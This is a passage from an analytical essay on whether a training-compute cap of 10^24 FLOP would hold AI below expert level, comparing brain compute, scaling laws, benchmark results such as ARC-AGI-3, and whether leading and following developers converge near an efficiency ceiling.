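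A second method scales up from a part of the brain whose job software can already do, such as the retina. A third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. The last, which Carlsmith treated only briefly, starts from how much information moves around the brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

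Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, puts the requirement at 10^21 FLOP/s and calls even that an underestimate. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, concedes that a couple of today's most brain-like algorithms seem to need a lot of compute to scale up. It argues that this is weak evidence, because nobody has put industrial effort into making them more efficient, and treats the question as open.

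The table converts these speeds to lifetime totals. The last column compares each total with the 10^28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA, their hypothetical automated researcher.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Lifetimes that fit into 10^24 FLOP | Human advantage over ASARA's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 100 | 6 OOM |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1 | 4 OOM |
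| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.01 | 2 OOM |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.000001 | none (ASARA is 100 times as efficient) |

Carlsmith's range alone produces the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden use, so their estimate of the gap allows for little error in the 10^28 figure. If Dettmers is right, human learning gives no reason to expect training to become more efficient.

Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to perform tasks, but training a system usually takes far more compute than using it. His example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A brain learns while it works, so multiplying its FLOP per second by the number of seconds in thirty years counts the compute for both learning and performing tasks, as long as the rate includes the compute for changing synapses.

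The estimates also assume ample memory and fast communication, which real computers may lack. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. That kind of workaround would use up part of a fixed FLOP budget.

### What a lifetime's worth of compute would buy under a cap

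The central estimate equals the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a developer who matched the efficiency of human learning could train an expert-level AI in one permitted run and then copy it. The cap would still limit how far developers could go beyond expert level, but it would no longer keep AI clearly below it.

At the low end of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of learning takes 10^22 FLOP, which is also the level below which the draft requires no approval. At the high end, it takes 10^26 FLOP, so training under the cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to be a hundred times as efficient as human learning to reach expert level.

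Present methods are far less efficient than human learning. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none could replace a human expert across a whole job. If human efficiency cannot be reached on digital hardware, the cap is much safer. Even a thousandfold efficiency gain would only reduce the 10^28 FLOP assumed for ASARA to ten times the cap.

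"Human level" is also an uneven standard, because matching human efficiency on one kind of ability doesn't imply matching it on another. A language model trained with 10^24 FLOP can already recall more facts than any person, while a person can run a project for months.

### Comparing the data

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day would take in about 330 million words in thirty years. A run at the cap would use about 1.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.4 trillion words, about 4,000 times as much as the person. Qwen 2.5's 18 trillion tokens are about 40,000 times as much as the person's total.

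The standard reply is that people also learn from their senses. At the commonly quoted rate of about ten million bits a second, the eyes send the brain around 6 × 10^15 bits over thirty years of waking life. That is more than a thousand times the 5 trillion bits in the text of a capped run. This count overstates how much information the eyes provide, because one glimpse is much like the next and most of the bits are predictable. People born blind also learn to speak and can become experts in most subjects, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words.

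Even if much of a person's ability comes from sensory experience, that doesn't narrow the gap in computation, because the 10^24 FLOP already includes the brain's processing of sights and sounds as well as words.

A learner that needs few examples does not necessarily need little computation. On the central estimate, a brain and a capped training run use the same total computation, so the brain, which sees far fewer words, uses about 4,000 times as much on each one. This extra computation may be part of why it learns more from each word. A capped developer is short of compute rather than text, and reproducing the brain's behaviour would greatly reduce the text needed but might save no FLOP.

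### Is the brain undertrained?

Davidson and Houlden's largest single gain beyond human learning comes from the idea that the brain has too little experience for its size. They treat each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and count one data point per second, or 10^9 in thirty years. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 × 10^15 data points, two million times as many.

With the 2022 constants, a network of that size and experience has a loss penalty of only 0.007 nats for its limited parameters, but 1.12 nats for its limited data. By the same formula, a model that balanced parameters and data well would reach the same loss with about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, almost 5 orders of magnitude less than the brain's 10^24. Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to correct the constants, wrote code for the calculation and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

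The answer depends heavily on what counts as a data point. The next table keeps the brain at 10^14 synapses and 10^24 FLOP and changes only the rate.

| Data points per second | Lifetime total | Compute for a balanced model with the same loss | Possible saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.8 OOM |
| 10 | 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.0 OOM |
| 100 | 10^11 | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 OOM |

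Nobody knows which row is right, or whether a brain has data points in the relevant sense. A second of conversation contains two or three words, while a second of vision may contain a lot of new detail or almost none.

Applying the law to a brain raises a more serious problem. A balanced model trained with 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP has about 340 million parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 from 2019, and is trained on about 8 billion tokens. Taken literally, the calculation implies that this model should be as capable as an adult human, which is plainly false. The brain must get much more from each data point than the formula allows, so the law's constants can't describe a brain, and there is no particular reason to think its exponents do. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to transformers trained on text, the largest of them about 6,000 times smaller than the brain by this count.

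Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a quite different law. They fall back on a biological argument that animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years, so evolution could only produce brains that work with little experience. This is plausible and suggests that a longer education would help a brain, but it doesn't show whether the gain would be tenfold or a hundred thousandfold.

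### What evolution contributed

The main objection to the 10^24 figure is that it leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the wiring, drives and learning rules of a newborn's brain. On this view, people learn quickly because most of the learning took place before they were born, and a fair comparison might have to count some of that selection as training.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can build into the brain. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's capacity at about 10^9 bits. Storing even one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100,000 times as much, so the genome can't contain the finished network, and people learn subjects like law and chemistry after birth. At 16 bits per parameter, 10^9 bits would hold about 60 million parameters, which is too few for even a modest language model.

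But a small amount of information can greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. Twenty well-chosen bits can narrow a million possible rules down to one. The genome has room for far more, including instructions about what to pay attention to, which patterns to expect and when to learn what. A billion bits is also much longer than the programs that define present training methods. So although the genome's small size rules out the idea that evolution supplied the knowledge itself, evolution could still have supplied a learning algorithm too intricate for people to find soon.

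This difference matters a great deal for a cap on training compute. Evolution did its search once, and each new brain inherits the result. Similarly, AI developers don't add the compute used to invent the transformer to the FLOP count of each model that uses it. If researchers found a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, they could use it in every later run without repeating the search.

Finding an algorithm as efficient as human learning might take a lot of compute, however. If each candidate had to be trained for a full lifetime before it could be judged, testing a thousand candidates would take 10^27 FLOP. Each run would stay within a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but few organisations could use the total unnoticed. If small tests were enough, the search would take far less compute. The evolution objection is therefore stronger as an argument that reaching human efficiency would take a long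 time than as an argument that it is impossible.

### Training on a child's share of text

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks have limits of 10 million and 100 million words, whereas large models use trillions (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the text in the first year was of a kind that children plausibly hear or read, and the rest came from other high-quality collections. The 2026 round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

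Contestants have found better ways to use scarce text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned to fill in words hidden from its training text, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. Several other strong entries combined this method with the usual next-word prediction.

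*BabyBabelLM* cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on child-directed speech did not consistently improve a model's grammar. This counts against one simple explanation of human efficiency, that the speech children hear is unusually good for learning.

BabyLM is a contest that limits training data but not FLOP. Entrants may train a model of any size for ten passes over 100 million words, or about 1.3 billion tokens in total. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a network with about 10^14 parameters on those tokens, as many as the brain has synapses. No entry has come close to that size, and a typical one is many thousands of times smaller, so the challenge hasn't tested whether a network as large as a brain could learn from the number of words a child encounters.

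The tests are also narrow. In one of the main tests, a model chooses the more grammatical of two similar sentences. A good score shows that grammar is learnable from 100 million words, but it doesn't measure other abilities a ten-year-old has, such as planning an event. On present evidence, better use of small datasets has closed part of the gap with human learners in grammar, but much less of the gap in general ability.

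### Learning new games

Games make it easier to compare practice time. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from late 2025, uses the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human players and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with 23 years of uninterrupted practice, a generous estimate for a professional player, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

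That ratio compares amounts of experience. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's brain would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 23 years of practice. Dividing that total over 60,000 years of play gives about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per second of the game. A network with 100 million parameters that made ten decisions a second would need about 8 × 10^9 FLOP per second of the game to play and train, a fiftieth as much. So a program can require thousands of times more practice than a person and still use less computation, because its network is so much smaller than the brain. The comparison is rough because the person's brain also does much more than play StarCraft.

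The essay also argues that AI systems can't adapt to anything new from a small amount of experience. Results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short puzzle games, contradict that as a general claim. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, gets no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

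The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scorer caps each level at 115% and gives later levels more weight. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent finishes only the first four, each with twice the human number of actions. Those levels carry 10/15 of the weight, so the agent scores 25% of 10/15, or about 17%.

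The human standard is less demanding than "humans can solve 100%" suggests. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it and use a result near the middle as the standard. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the standard at launch was tougher: the second-best of the ten.

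*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' earlier report, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. This is reasonable for learning within a game, but it leaves out two kinds of computation that matter here.

The score ignores the thinking a model does between moves. Astra's standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. At MIRI's rough price for training, a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, this would pay for about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 10^18 FLOP in a twenty-minute session. Astra may therefore have used a few hundred times as much computation as a person to find its shorter solutions, though part of the price is presumably profit. Scores are lower on a much tighter budget. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an entry that scored 16.53 out of 100 on hidden games in a contest that allows nine hours on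 an isolated machine.

The comparison also leaves out prior training. A human tester has already had twenty or thirty years of learning, which took perhaps 10^24 FLOP. The size of Astra's training run is undisclosed, and the largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about 500 times as much compute as the human. Astra shows that training with a very large amount of compute can produce a fast learner, but not that 10^24 FLOP would be enough.

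A score can change greatly without new training. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it off.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The organisers suspect that practice also helped on their earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had given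 it the code.

A fair test of training efficiency would fix the training FLOP, keep games similar to those in the test out of the training data, and then measure how quickly the trained models learn. ARC-AGI-3 could measure learning speed, but its leaderboard doesn't control for training FLOP.

### Why the human figure is not an upper bound

If the central estimate is roughly right, human learning produces an expert with about 10^24 operations. The ceiling on training efficiency would then be at least as high as the efficiency of human learning, unless brains do something that digital computers can copy only with far more operations. That is a real possibility because, as Davidson and Houlden point out, evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, whereas an AI company has to fit its algorithm to the chips it has.

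Nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible learner. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not skill at chemistry or programming, and it was constrained by a limited supply of food and the need for a head small enough to be born. Evolution also preserves poor designs. Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs all the way down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain evolved in the same way, so it probably contains inefficient designs too.

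Carlsmith's figures also suggest that the least computation that could produce a human expert may be well below 10^24 FLOP. He asked how much computation would be enough to match the brain, which is easier to establish than the minimum, and he warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. How far below 10^24 FLOP the minimum lies is guesswork, as are the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for gains beyond human learning.

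## The view that approaching a limit brings followers level with leaders

If there is a limit to what a developer can get out of 10^24 FLOP, a leader close to it has little room to pull further ahead, while a follower still has room to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" one whose budget never changes, and conclude that the leader's advantage eventually almost disappears. Developers under a compute cap would differ only in efficiency, not in budget, but much the same mathematics applies.

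### Why a growing budget buys a shrinking lead

Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Both get the same yearly gains from cheaper hardware (g_h = 1.4) and better algorithms (g_a = 2.8). The leader also increases its spending by a factor of g_i = 3.57 a year, which is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute from 2010 to 2022 divided by 1.4. After t years, the gap in loss is

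ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^−α

C₀ is the starting compute, and A = 1070 and α = 0.155 are taken from the 2022 scaling law. The irreducible loss is the same for both developers, so it cancels, leaving the difference between two quantities that both shrink towards zero.

The gap starts at zero, so it has to rise before it falls. To find the peak, let m = ln(g_a g_h) = 1.37 and s = ln(g_a g_h g_i) = 2.64, the growth rates of the two developers' effective compute. The gap is proportional to e^(−αmt) − e^(−αst), and its slope is zero when

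m · e^(−αmt) = s · e^(−αst), which gives t = ln(s/m) / [α(s − m)]

With these figures, t is about 3.3 years. The table follows the gap for longer.

| Years | Leader's budget relative to the meek developer's | Loss gap (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (peak) | about 70× | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.09 |
| 20 | 10^11× | 0.01 |

After ten years the leader spends 340,000 times as much and has less than half of its peak advantage.

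Neither A nor C₀ appears in the formula for t, so the starting budget doesn't affect how long the gap takes to peak, but the exponent does. With Kaplan's older value of 0.057, the gap peaks after 9.1 years, which Gundlach and colleagues give as about ten. The years are counted from when the meek developer's budget was enough to train a leading model. That was 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For GPT-2's budget of $25,000 to $50,000 it was 2019, which puts the peak in the early to mid 2020s.

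### How well the data fit

Gundlach and colleagues also convert loss into MMLU scores, using an S-shaped curve. The modelled gap between the leader's and followers' scores is small at first, then large, then small again. If a task needs five right answers in a row, a model's chance of success is its score raised to the fifth power, and the leader's advantage lasts longer.

The real data support convergence more clearly for the price of using models than for the cost of training them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score of any model with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023–2024 and then closed quickly. This is weak evidence about competition between developers, because a leading company can sell a small, cheap model alongside its best one and can train the small one on the large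 one's output.

They had no compute figures for training budgets, so they used parameter counts, which are available only for open models. By this rough measure, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing, and they judged the data inconclusive. Their theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still open in 2025 is consistent with it, but also with a theory in which the gap never closes. A research brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes the price data, too, as suggestive but sparse.

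Newer evidence comes from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

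Some of this may only reflect an increase in the number of models, since the tenth best of many models tends to be closer to the top than the tenth best of a few. A second result is harder to explain that way. Raman and colleagues looked at 12 developers' successive models in categories such as coding and maths. If a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more there. They found that noise in the ratings probably couldn't produce this pattern alone.

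None of these comparisons holds training compute fixed, and Raman and colleagues don't claim to have found what causes the narrowing. Voters may also struggle to tell two good answers apart, in which case ratings could converge even if ability on hard problems did not.

### Two developers under the same cap

Suppose two developers each spend 10^24 FLOP on a training run. If the follower is E times as efficient as the 2022 recipe and the leader is R times as efficient as the follower, the gap is

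ΔL = A(E · 10^24)^−α · (1 − R^−α)

For a tenfold lead, the last factor is 0.30, so the gap is always 30% of the follower's reducible loss. With E = 1, the follower has 0.20 nats of reducible loss and the leader 0.14, a gap of about 0.06. If both become 10,000 times as efficient, the gap falls to about 0.015. These numbers are only illustrative, because the tenfold lead is arbitrary and a 10,000-fold gain extrapolates the scaling law a long way.

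In this example the follower never catches up in research. It would always need ten times the compute to match the leader, which is more than the cap allows. If both triple their efficiency every year, the follower stays about two years behind, but that lag makes less and less difference to the loss.

Even the smaller gap would be easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer needs about 2.65/ΔL tokens of ordinary text to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. That is 43 tokens for the first gap and 180, or about a paragraph, for the second.

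The leader might also keep its best methods secret and improve faster. Suppose the two start level, and the leader then triples its efficiency every year while the follower doubles its own. The formula for the peak still applies, with the leader's extra progress in place of its extra spending. The gap peaks at 0.034 nats after about seven years, when the leader is roughly 20 times as efficient as the follower, and then declines even though the leader's efficiency advantage keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, makes the general point that private discoveries delay convergence but don't prevent it, as long as shared progress never stops completely.

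### When the lead itself shrinks

The analysis so far has assumed no limit on efficiency. A limit gives the follower a second way to catch up, because it makes further progress harder for the leader first. The table shows this for a follower one order of magnitude (OOM) behind, using a simplified version of Davidson and Houlden's growth model that assumes returns to research are proportional to the number of OOMs left before the limit.

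| Leader's distance from the ceiling | Follower's distance | Follower's returns relative to the leader's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 OOM | 11 OOM | 1.1× |
| 5 OOM | 6 OOM | 1.2× |
| 2 OOM | 3 OOM | 1.5× |
| 1 OOM | 2 OOM | 2× |

This assumption is also illustrative, because nobody has measured how returns fall near a ceiling. Under it, two developers who put in the same research effort each cover the same fraction of their remaining distance to the ceiling every year, so the lead shrinks by that fraction too. In the next table, the leader starts with the tenfold lead, and the ceiling is 100 times the follower's present efficiency.

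| Distance covered | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Lead in efficiency | Loss gap (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10× | 0.061 |
| half | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2× | 0.023 |
| three quarters | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.8× | 0.010 |
| all | 10^26 | 10^26 | none | 0 |

Both developers end up level, with 0.10 nats of reducible loss left.

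How long this takes depends on how far away the ceiling is. If the leader is currently tripling its efficiency every year, its lead halves in about a year and a half when the ceiling is one OOM away, and in more than fourteen years when the ceiling is ten OOM away.

A follower with fewer researchers is worse off. Suppose it puts in half the leader's effort, and progress is proportional to effort. If the leader starts one OOM from the ceiling, the follower's doubled returns offset its smaller effort, and it soon starts to gain. If the leader starts ten OOMs away, the follower loses ground for a long time. The lead grows from one OOM to about three, and starts to shrink only once the leader has covered 70% of its initial distance to the ceiling.

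Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap between any two developers whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially eventually closes. In chess, their example, a cheap smartphone now beats the world champion as reliably as a supercomputer would. For most measures without an upper limit, the gap doesn't close. The exceptions grow more slowly than log log C, which increases by only 0.69 when compute is squared.

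Fogelson and colleagues' example of a measure without a limit is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. They assume that a leader and a meek developer both start at GPT-4's level in 2023, and that the time horizon of leading models doubles every seven months. With their constants, the leader's advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years. After ten years it is under 3 points, and the meek developer's model completes 97% of these tasks. Yet the leader's time horizon is then about 14,000 hours, compared with 67 hours for the meek developer. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

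A constant tenfold lead under a cap would also make developers converge on exam scores but not on time horizons. An efficiency ceiling, by contrast, limits effective compute itself. Two developers who both reach it have the same effective compute, so on this model they should do equally well on every measure, whether or not that measure has an upper limit. The case for full convergence therefore depends much more on the ceiling than on the floor.

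### Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Engineers in another field have already worked their way up to a proven limit. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that the rate R at which anyone can send data reliably through a simple noisy channel satisfies

R < W log₂(1 + SNR)

W is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. To send one bit per second per hertz, for example, the signal must be at least as strong as the noise. Shannon also proved that codes can come arbitrarily close to this limit, but his proof used random codes that were far too complex to decode.

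*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes how engineers closed the gap. The table converts the paper's figures from decibels (dB) into the signal power a system needs, relative to the minimum for its data rate.

| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power relative to the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6× |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8× |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17× |
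| LDPC code, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.009× |
| LDPC code, theoretical threshold | 0.0045 dB | 1.001× |

In the 1970s, a secret error-correcting code close to the limit would have let its owner transmit with little more than half the power that NASA needed. After 1993, even the best possible code could save at most about 15% of the power that the turbo code needed.

The knowledge also spread quickly. Many researchers at first thought the inventors of turbo codes had made a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes provided a second way to approach the limit. Robert Gallager had invented them by the early 1960s, but the field largely forgot them for more than thirty years. Shortly after the turbo code appeared, David MacKay at Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently rediscovered codes of this kind. Experience with the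 established methods was no great advantage. Algebraic codes had dominated the field for decades but were not the way to reach the limit, and Claude Berrou, one of the inventors of turbo codes, was a professor of circuit design.

All this makes convergence near a limit plausible, but the comparison with AI training is loose. Coding engineers knew exactly where the limit was, so they could tell from the 2.5 dB gap that a large improvement was still possible, even when progress was slow. AI developers don't know where their limit is, so a plateau in efficiency could mean that they are near the ceiling or that nobody has yet had the right idea. Shannon's formula also limits signal power, not computation. It is more like the floor on loss than the ceiling on training efficiency, and nobody has proved a comparable ceiling.

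New codes were also easy to check, because their inventors published them and any laboratory could simulate them. By contrast, a developer who hears a rumour about a rival's training method has to guess the details and may need a large training run to test them.

Even a proven limit holds only for the problem it describes. In 1994 engineers released V.34, the "ultimate modem standard", which used advanced coding to send up to 28.8 kilobits a second over a telephone line. Four years later its successor, V.90, reached 56 or 64 kilobits a second without any coding, by sending data directly over the telephone network's digital backbone. AI developers can likewise change the training data or the task so that the old limit no longer applies.

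### What convergence under a cap requires

This view assumes that the two developers share a ceiling. That is a reasonable guess given the same chips and much the same text, but private data could give one of them a higher ceiling. If the follower's ceiling is 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and the leader's is three times as high, a gap of about 0.016 nats remains permanently. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by saying that all models approach the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether this explanation holds for reinforcement learning or for models that train on their own synthetic data, since such models may learn different things instead of learning the same thing more or less well.

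The follower also has to obtain the leader's methods or find equivalent ones, which diminishing returns don't guarantee. In Raman and colleagues' theory, gaps are sure to close if returns to investment fall towards zero and followers keep improving by at least some fixed share of the distance they are behind. A follower that has run out of ideas doesn't meet the second condition. So far, open models have often matched proprietary ones in less than a year, according to work that Fogelson and colleagues cite. At threefold yearly progress, a one-year lag gives the leader only a threefold advantage, worth about 0.03 nats at 10^24 FLOP. But those followers could increase their training compute, which a developer already at the cap could not do.

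Finally, convergence requires the cap to last for many years. If efficiency triples every year and the lead stays at a factor of ten, the loss gap takes more than eight years to fall from 0.06 to 0.015 nats. At 1.57× a year, the rate from the small experiments with public methods and data, it takes about twenty years. The research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow convergence further, because the follower needs new methods even more than the leader does. If the restrictions stopped all progress in efficiency, including the spread of existing methods, the loss gap from a tenfold lead would stay at 0.06 nats while the agreement held.

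## The view that leaders stay ahead near a limit

Better training methods help followers match what leaders could do last year, but they also help the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the falling cost of a given level of performance the access effect, and the rise in the performance a given budget can achieve the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By the time a small developer can afford to match an old leading model, the leader has usually trained a better one.

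Pilz and colleagues concede that a performance ceiling reduces the leaders' advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little.

### What survives when budgets are equal

In their basic model, performance is p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f is an algorithmic efficiency that all developers share. A leader is ahead only because its compute budget is larger. If every developer trains at the same compute cap, the model predicts equal performance.

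For developers at the cap, the performance effect preserves a lead only if their values of f differ. Pilz and colleagues think such differences are realistic. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

They also point out that even with a cap on training compute, a leader near a ceiling can run more copies of its model, or faster ones, if it has more chips.

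### How much developers differ in efficiency

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated these differences from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln[y/(1 − y)] = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, and C is its training compute. δ is the progress that all developers shared by the release date, ν is the developer's own advantage, and ε covers effects specific to the model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and 1.4 at 80%.

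Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so an advantage of ν is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/0.79). By this measure, the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, are about 61 times as efficient as the baseline of small developers, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

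At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last.

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
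| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If the true number were a tenth as large, compute would account for about 2.1 of the improvement instead of 2.9, and the odd negative term would shrink to about −0.5. Compute was still the main driver when they left out all models whose compute figures came from that source.

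This result could support either side on whether leaders would stay ahead under a compute cap. Mertens and colleagues doubt that any company or country can stay dominant at the frontier without more compute than its rivals, and a cap would deny everyone that advantage. But with equal compute, only efficiency would separate developers, and the study finds large differences in efficiency.

The second reading fits the evidence better. The 80% to 90% figure comes from top models released well over a year apart, with a roughly 5,000-fold difference in compute. Rivals under a cap would release models at the same time with the same compute, so only ν and ε would separate them. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14%, and the peculiarities of individual models 47%. Without compute's share, the developer would account for roughly a fifth of the remaining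 variation and individual models for about 70%. Models trained with equal compute could therefore still differ greatly, but the same company would not necessarily lead each time.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit developers to slightly more compute than was used to train Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that developers' own methods matter more for small models than for frontier models, so a low cap might make those methods more important than they are now.

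The study provides very little information about the companies most likely to lead. Its estimate for OpenAI converts to about 10 times the baseline efficiency, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 550 times. A developer's advantage can also include the hidden compute of a teacher model. The data end in March 2025, exclude reasoning models and come mainly from one benchmark. A check on hard maths problems gave similar overall results, but the spread between individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on maths.

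### A ceiling too far away to matter

Developers can't converge at an efficiency ceiling until they get near it, and a cap could easily end before then. If efficiency triples every year, reaching a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, takes more than twelve years. At 1.57× a year, the rate in small experiments with public methods, it takes about thirty.

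The 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies is some evidence that the limit is not close, because models that were all near the same limit couldn't differ that much. But some of the spread must come from models built for different purposes, and a company's best model could be near the limit even if its weaker models are far from it.

While the ceiling is far off, the leader also gets new abilities first. Pilz and colleagues note that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, improve sharply with a small increase in compute. A leader that has just passed such a threshold is the only one with the ability until a follower's methods improve, even if the two models' losses are almost the same.

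This is a good argument against expecting equal efficiency soon, though loss and exam scores could still converge, as in the two-developer calculation. It assumes that research continues at about its present pace. AI systems that did the research could bring developers close to the limit in a few years, but the first developer to have them would probably pull ahead before efficiencies converged.

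### Secret methods and private data

Developers may not face the same limit if one of them has methods or data that the others cannot get. Pilz and colleagues describe methods spreading through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Data can stay private for longer, because an engineer who joins a rival can bring training ideas but cannot legally bring millions of customer records. Pilz and colleagues think that a concentration of good data in one company could shift the competition considerably. They add that better algorithms reduce how much data a model needs, which would make such a collection less valuable over time.

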